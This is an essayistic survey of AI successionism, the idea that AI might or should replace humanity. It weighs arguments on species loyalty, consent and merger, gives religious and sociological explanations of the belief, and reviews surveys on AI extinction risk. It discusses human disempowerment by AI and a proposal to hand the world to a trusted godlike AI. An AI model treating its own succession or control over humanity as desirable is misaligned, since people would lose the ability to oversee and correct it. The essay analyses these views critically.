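Waiting looks far more sensible. If a civilisation could last a billion years, studying consciousness for the first ten thousand would take 0.001% of that time. A successionist could reply that humanity might destroy itself while it waited. Even a 0.1% risk of extinction per century adds up to nearly 10% over ten thousand years, which matters much more than the lost time. This is a good argument for having machines ready as a backup, but a backup doesn't require humans to disappear. *Why I am not a successionist*,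 an essay against replacement, agrees that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

### Is it a prejudice to prefer humans?

Shiller compares attachment to one's own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. *Why I am not a successionist* openly defends that attachment. Its author would rather see our actual descendants spread across the planets than a "better" AI, even if the descendants were slower and total well-being were lower. The philosopher Bernard Williams had taken a similar position in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the world would be better without us, and he thought a human could properly take the humans' side.

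Successionists can object that racists also felt their loyalties were natural, and they are right that feeling a loyalty doesn't justify it. But racism harms people who exist. If people decide not to build digital minds, no digital mind suffers as a result, just as parents who stop at one child don't wrong a second child who was never born.

The comparison becomes much fairer once conscious machines exist. Parents may feed their own children first, but they may not enslave other people's, and the same limit would protect conscious machines. Singer similarly argues that equal suffering should get equal weight in animals and humans. That principle alone doesn't imply that humans should disappear to make room for happier creatures. Page's charge would therefore be fair against someone who ignored a conscious machine's pain, but Musk, by his own account, had said only that he wanted humans to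 survive.

### Who has to agree

Consent plays no part in Page's contest, in which the best minds win. Shiller, like Sutton, wants the change to be voluntary, but evolution would work against a voluntary extinction.

If 99% of people chose artificial children and 1% went on having human ones, about 80 million people would be left once everyone else had died of old age. If their numbers doubled every generation and their children shared their outlook, there would be more than ten billion humans again after seven generations, or about two hundred years. This is an example of Fisher's theorem, though Verdon might not like the result. Humanity would die out by consent only if almost everyone agreed, generation after generation. Otherwise, for humanity to die out, somebody would have to stop the minority from having children or leave them too little land to live on.

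Successionists might answer that no generation has ever consented to the next one, since people have babies without others' permission and the old lose power to the young whether they like it or not. However, a baby arrives among millions of others, lives under the same laws and takes decades to acquire any influence, so no couple can have a child who displaces everyone else's.

Faggella does seem to want the public to face the question, though the symposium was invitation-only. On the London Futurists podcast, he discussed a coming "political singularity", when people realise that whether to create an AI with godlike powers, and on what conditions, has become more important than any other political issue.

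### Humanist replies in 2026

On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the time of AI. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers in the industrial age, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo XIV warns that AI threatens human dignity with new forms of dehumanisation, and writes that "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

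Samuel takes this to mean that people may use technology to cure diseases but shouldn't use it to augment the species. That distinction would be hard to maintain, since a vaccine gives a healthy person an immunity they never had, and hardly anyone thinks it makes them less human. But the sentence itself is about dignity, and someone could stay profoundly human in that sense with a lot of hardware in their body. The sentence is much harder to reconcile with Faggella's hopes, because people who have been replaced can't remain human.

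The Vatican's theological document *Quo vadis, humanitas* (March 2026) discusses transhumanism and posthumanism by name. It describes personal identity as "a gift and a task", and speaks of shaping it "starting from the body given". On this view, people do have to work on themselves, but someone who uploaded their mind and discarded their body would be rejecting what they were meant to start from. Readers who don't believe that God gave them their bodies will want another reason to treat the body as more than raw material.

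Samuel wants a humanism that helps people decide which changes to accept, because humans have always changed. Farming changed what people ate, and the new diet reshaped their jaws. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the belief in a fixed set of human traits "the naive version of humanism". In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor adopts the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that humans have no finished nature and must continually make themselves. She worries that AI systems, which learn from records of the past, will reflect that past back at people and make it harder for them to become anything new.

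This seems close to Kurzweil's definition of humans, which an ambitious machine could also meet. But if being human means making yourself, nobody else can do it for you, and people who had handed the future to a successor would have little left to make.

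## Religious and sociological explanations of these beliefs

Pope Leo XIV opposes leaving humanity behind, but the religious-studies scholar Robert Geraci argues that engineers largely inherited their hope of doing so from Judaism and Christianity. Few of these engineers believe in God, and most people with the same religious background have never wanted to become software. A good explanation has to account for both facts, and it should be kept separate from the question of whether the forecasts are true.

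### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) compares popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, and finds the same features in both.

| Feature | In the apocalypses | In the robotics books |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Good people suffer in an evil world | Minds depend on bodies that learn slowly and die |
| A new world | God sets up a heavenly kingdom | Intelligent machines inhabit a virtual world |
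| New bodies | The saved receive pure, angelic bodies | People become software, which anyone can copy, so they need not die |

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, adds that nobody can prevent the outcome in either case, because God has planned it or evolution is bound to produce it. His main evidence comes from Moravec and Kurzweil. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about dying, and both men expect computers to bring back the dead. Kurzweil has written that people need a new religion, and Hugo de Garis thinks the machines might be gods. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that Christian apocalypses often have two stages, in which Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before its destruction. Moravec likewise predicts a comfortable retirement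 for humans on Earth, followed by a universe of pure mind.

Kevin Warwick fits this pattern less well. Like the others, he complains about the limits of the human brain, but he wants to add computers to his body rather than leave it.

The parallels with religion are real, but the features are broad enough to fit the campaign that eradicated smallpox. People suffered because their bodies were vulnerable, doctors promised a world without the disease, and vaccination changed people's bodies so that they could live in it.

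Geraci's comparison of Japan with the United States is more useful because he looks for a difference. In Shinto, spiritual power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. In these views, a robot can be sacred without anyone having to leave their body for a machine. If Geraci is right, Japanese engineers should be less interested in uploading than American ones. However, he offers examples rather than counts, and he says the subject needs far more data.

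A larger problem is that a shared background can't explain why only some people hold a belief. American engineers and dentists grew up in the same culture. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

Geraci also argues that such books bring their authors prestige and affect public funding. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one. Kurzweil spoke to the US Congress in support of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Congress doubled its spending on the field. William Bainbridge, who ran a programme at the National Science Foundation, helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wants to make uploading possible. Google helped pay for Kurzweil's Singularity University, which received more than 1,200 applications for its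 first 40 places.

The evidence for prestige is good, but the evidence for funding is weaker, because Congress had plenty of ordinary commercial reasons to pay for nanotechnology, and cyborgs and superintelligent machines came up as a concern in the debate over the bill. Geraci also accepts that most Western robotics research doesn't depend on promises of immortality.

### Noble, Teilhard and Huxley

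The historian David Noble traced the connection much further back in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He began with the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who taught that the practical arts were part of humanity's original likeness to God. Later Christians concluded that people could use these arts to recover some of what Adam had lost. Noble followed this hope through medieval monks and Francis Bacon to the builders of atomic bombs, spacecraft and AI. He complained that people who aim at transcendence tend to neglect ordinary human needs.

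This explains the engineers better than Geraci's account does, since the people who passed the tradition on often made things themselves. But it is easy to trace a tradition through a thousand years by choosing devout inventors, and a history of drains, looms and tinned food would include many more people who wanted to make money.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued in *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death in 1955, that evolution has a goal. In his account, matter produces life, life produces thought, and thought forms a layer around the Earth that he called the noosphere. He expected minds to converge on an "Omega Point", which he identified with Christ. Kurzweil describes much the same progression in his six epochs, which end with intelligence spreading through the universe, but he gives Christ no role in it.

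The biologist Julian Huxley, who did not believe in a personal God, wrote an admiring introduction to the English edition. In a 1957 essay he had proposed the name "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity can transcend itself, with "man remaining man". Huxley popularised the word for a much milder idea than Moravec's future.

None of this shows that Kurzweil got his forecast from Teilhard. In 1929, decades before Teilhard's book appeared, Bernal, a Marxist, described linked minds spreading into space.

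### Does the origin of an idea matter?

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, divides religious prophecies and AI forecasts into the same six stages, from a corrupt world through tribulation to utopia, and mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. Thelot concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow, because an idea with a disreputable origin can still be true. Nuclear weapons exist, for example, even though warnings of nuclear war also resemble the Book of Revelation.

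Geraci takes a more careful view in *Engineering Prophecies*. He thinks the parallels cast doubt on the forecasts, because no apocalyptic vision has come true so far, but he notes that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to actual technical achievements. Kurzweil also denies that his forecasts rest on destiny, and anyone can check the price of computing without relying on religious ideas such as the Omega Point.

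The origins of a belief matter when it has no other support. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of a book by the science writer Adam Becker, describes how Kurzweil's father died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that nanobots will collect from his own brain. He says the result would be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live".

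No trend in computing supports that claim, and grief explains it very well. The religious and psychological explanations are most convincing for the parts of the forecasts that the trends support least, such as resurrection, immortality and the confidence that everything will turn out for the best. They are much less useful for judging whether chips will get cheaper.

### Do forecasters expect to be saved in time?

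If fear of death drives the forecasts, forecasters should expect the predicted change to arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the computer scientist Pattie Maes had looked up people who publicly predicted mind uploading and found that each expected it at about the time they would turn seventy, but nobody kept her data.

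Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Colleagues had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when a prediction gave a range. Some needed interpretation, such as an "Omega point" that one author expected in 2040. The test then had three steps:

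1. Keep the 55 predictions for which it was possible to estimate how long the predictor would live.
2. Compare the predicted year with the expected year of death.
3. Count how many predictions fall within five years of that death, before or after.

Only 12 of the 55 (22%) did. If the gaps were spread evenly over the sixty years around the predictors' deaths, about nine would land in that window by chance, so 12 is unremarkable. AI Impacts later compared age with predicted time to AI in a version of the same data and found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

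Kurzweil comes close to fitting the law, since he will be 81 in 2029. But in case he dies before then, he plans to leave instructions for robots to scan his frozen body.

AI Impacts points out a gap in the test. Human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from death, whereas uploading might. Wishful thinking could therefore distort predictions of uploading without affecting predictions of AI, and nobody kept the data from the only study of uploading predictions.

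Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern. About a third of the predictions they attributed to experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. A date that near makes the work seem important, but nobody can soon prove it wrong. It would also fall within the lifetime of most people who were under sixty when they chose it, whether or not they feared death.

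Armstrong and Sotala mistakenly concluded that experts predict no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a spreadsheet column as recording whether people were experts, when it recorded how people arrived at their predictions. Kurzweil and Moravec were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then counted the predictions again, using AI Impacts' grouping of the predictors. Among people working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. This may be because people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it.

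### A clear conscience

Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation that applies particularly to AI developers. Someone who builds AI, thinks it might kill everyone and wants to be a good person faces a painful conflict. They could resolve it by leaving the job, or by telling themselves that the risk is low or that the good guys had better build it first. Less commonly, they could decide that being replaced by AI would be good. Kulveit predicts that ideologies supporting this view will be assembled from existing ideas, including ideas about how bad humans are.

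This explanation can't account for where successionism came from, because Moravec first published on uploading in 1978, when no computer threatened anybody. It might explain why the idea spreads now, though nobody seems to have tested this. If it does, successionism should be more common among people building advanced AI than among equally well-informed people outside AI companies, and most common among builders who think the risk is high.

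### When an industry plans by its own forecast

Engineers also have a more ordinary reason to think of technical progress as unstoppable. Their industry organises itself around a forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

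In the chip industry, the prophecy worked by coordinating investment. A new generation of chips requires new lithography machines, chemicals, wafers and design software, and a company that finishes its part years before the others has no buyers. In the 1990s American chip makers began to publish a shared roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. It listed the transistor sizes the industry would need in each of roughly the next fifteen years, and the problems nobody yet knew how to solve.

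Suppose a new generation needs ten suppliers. If each supplier thinks every other one has a 90% chance of being ready on time, it will estimate only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that all nine will be ready, and may decide not to invest. If a roadmap raises each estimate to 99%, the combined chance rises to 91%, which makes suppliers more likely to invest and so helps the forecast come true.

Physical limits can keep chipmakers from meeting the targets in the semiconductor industry's roadmap. The 2001 edition forecast that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by about 2010, but speeds levelled off at 3 to 4 gigahertz because faster chips got too hot. Moore's law also didn't depend on this particular roadmap, since transistor counts kept rising after the last edition came out in 2016.

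Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone a little differently. They report that Moore's law holds up well and seems to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. Kurzweil could fairly take this as support, but the trend is robust as long as companies keep competing and investing, which people can change.

A single company can't change the trend, however, because a supplier that ignored the roadmap would lose its customers while everyone else carried on. The trend therefore looks inevitable to the people working on it, even though they are producing it together. I think this explains the engineers' fatalism better than the influence of the Book of Revelation does.

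The belief that the development of superintelligence cannot be stopped may come true in the same way as the rumour about the bank. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a big AI company who said that "we cannot stop at this point" and expected a benevolent AI to end up ruling everyone. If staff at every company believe that the others cannot stop, none of them will stop.

### Lanier and Winner

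Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, blamed the engineers' philosophy. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience is unreal or unimportant.
4. Something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity and culture.
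5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed.
6. Computers will soon take control of matter and life, perhaps in about 2020, and being human will become impossible or unrecognisable.

Lanier called the sixth belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. He thought the others prepared people to accept it. Someone who already regards a person as a pattern has little reason to object to moving that pattern to a computer.

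His practical objection was that real computers, unlike the ideal ones in the theory, break for reasons nobody can work out, and he saw no evidence that people could write software able to improve itself. This part of his argument looks weaker now that AI models complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. He also said that a computer can pass the Turing test either because the machine has become cleverer or because the judge has become less demanding, a point that has held up better. His example was Americans who borrow money unnecessarily to improve credit ratings calculated by simple programs.

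Kurzweil, the main target of Lanier's manifesto, replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that he agreed with Lanier about subjective experience. This means he rejected at least one of the six beliefs, so they are less closely linked than Lanier suggested.

The political theorist Langdon Winner was more concerned about who makes the decisions. In *Are Humans Obsolete?* (2002), he objected that writers who announce a posthuman future treat it as the next step in evolution, which leaves the public nothing to decide. He had earlier written that modern societies sleepwalk through technical changes that reshape people's lives as thoroughly as new laws would.

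Forecasts don't have to have this effect. Bill Joy used Kurzweil's and Moravec's predictions to call for limits on research. Winner's objection applies to forecasters who also say that nothing can be done to prevent the outcome. It also applies to some people who want humanity to survive. Teslo describes a proposal by Scott Alexander that, once "we" are satisfied that a godlike AI shares our values, we should let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Most people would presumably have no say in that decision.

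### Is merger a kind of extinction?

Émile Torres thinks the public has also misunderstood the choice it might face. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that merging with AI and being succeeded by it are both versions of "pro-extinctionism", because *Homo sapiens* disappears either way.

Torres attributes this outlook to the "TESCREAL" movement. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The label is useful for tracing how ideas passed between these groups, but it covers both people who want to stop superintelligence and people racing to build it, so it doesn't predict their actions very well.

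Torres divides the process into two steps. People first create or become posthumans, and posthumans then replace everyone else. Some people want only the first step, a position Torres calls the "coexistence view". Torres considers it implausible because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

This is a strong warning, but Torres goes too far in using the word "obviously" to describe the outcome. People have wiped out many animals, but they protect elephants and whales, which they could easily do without. Torres also counts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the pro-extinctionists, while admitting that Amodei would probably never say in public that humanity should die out. But supporting something that might lead to extinction isn't the same as supporting extinction.

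Transhumanists' more basic objection is that gradual, chosen change isn't extinction. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who loves humanity for its capacity to flourish and not because it is *Homo sapiens*. Anders Sandberg argues that people have a right to modify their own bodies, and that nobody may stop him if he wants green skin.

Biologists similarly distinguish extinction from "pseudoextinction", in which a species disappears by slowly evolving into another and its descendants are still alive. Torres is right that the species would end. But if everyone chose the changes and nobody died of them, that ending would be very different from a massacre, and using one word for both hides most of what people care about.

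The objection depends on the change being both gradual and chosen. On Kurzweil's figures, the biological share of a merged mind could fall to a thousandth in a little over thirteen years, which leaves little time to reconsider. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* adds that a lemur-like ancestor of ours could not have imagined a good human life, and that we are no better placed to judge a posthuman one. People might agree to every small step without being able to agree to the eventual result. A right to change one's body, for example by having green skin, also doesn't help someone who wants to keep an ordinary brain in an economy run by people who have altered theirs.

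### What surveys have asked

No large survey seems to have asked AI researchers or the public whether they would accept being replaced by machines, though several have asked how likely a disaster is.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A majority said at least 5%, and between 38% and 51% said at least 10%, depending on how the question was worded. These estimates don't show whether respondents would welcome such an outcome, so a successionist and someone campaigning for a ban could give the same answer.

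*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of about 1,100 American adults. In it, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". The two figures total 105.1%, so at least 5% agreed with both. Half also agreed that people must respect the personhood of a language model that develops the capacity to suffer. People can respect a machine's personhood and still want humans to stay in charge, so this doesn't show support for succession either.

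*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) uses a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers to examine whether the few powerful voices who dominate public debate represent the field. Because such voices may not be representative, there is good reason to be wary of judging researchers' views on succession by those of famous successionists.

The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks, overheard people say that humanity could disappear if something better took its place, but thought this was not a common view. The audience at Faggella's New York symposium applauded a similar idea, and de Garis's audiences split almost evenly, but both groups had chosen to attend.

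A useful survey would have to separate several meanings of "replacement". Someone might accept enhanced descendants but not separate machines, or conscious machines but not unconscious ones. They might also accept a change everyone had agreed to but reject the same change if a company imposed it.
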